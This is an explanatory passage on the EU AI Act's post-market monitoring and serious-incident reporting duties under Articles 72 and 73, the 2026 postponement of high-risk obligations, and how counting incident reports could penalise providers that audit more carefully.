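The European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to collect data after release. Under Article 72, they must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires them to tell the authorities about serious incidents, which include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

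According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Since August 2025, separate rules have required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

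The reporting duty covers only incidents that somebody has noticed. Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it, or reasonably likely did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread incidents or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If nobody connects a rejected job application with a fault in the software, the provider never has to report it.

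Article 72 goes further by requiring providers to look for problems instead of waiting for them. But it doesn't specifically require a random audit or a follow-up of silent users, so a provider might try to comply using mostly complaints and error logs. A provider that audits at random will probably find a larger number of serious incidents than one that waits for complaints, and it will have to report them. Regulators who compare providers by the number of reports would therefore tend to penalise the more careful ones.

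Neither article would have helped the translator. A general chatbot that answers a tax question is not normally a high-risk system, and a fine for using the wrong form is not a serious incident.
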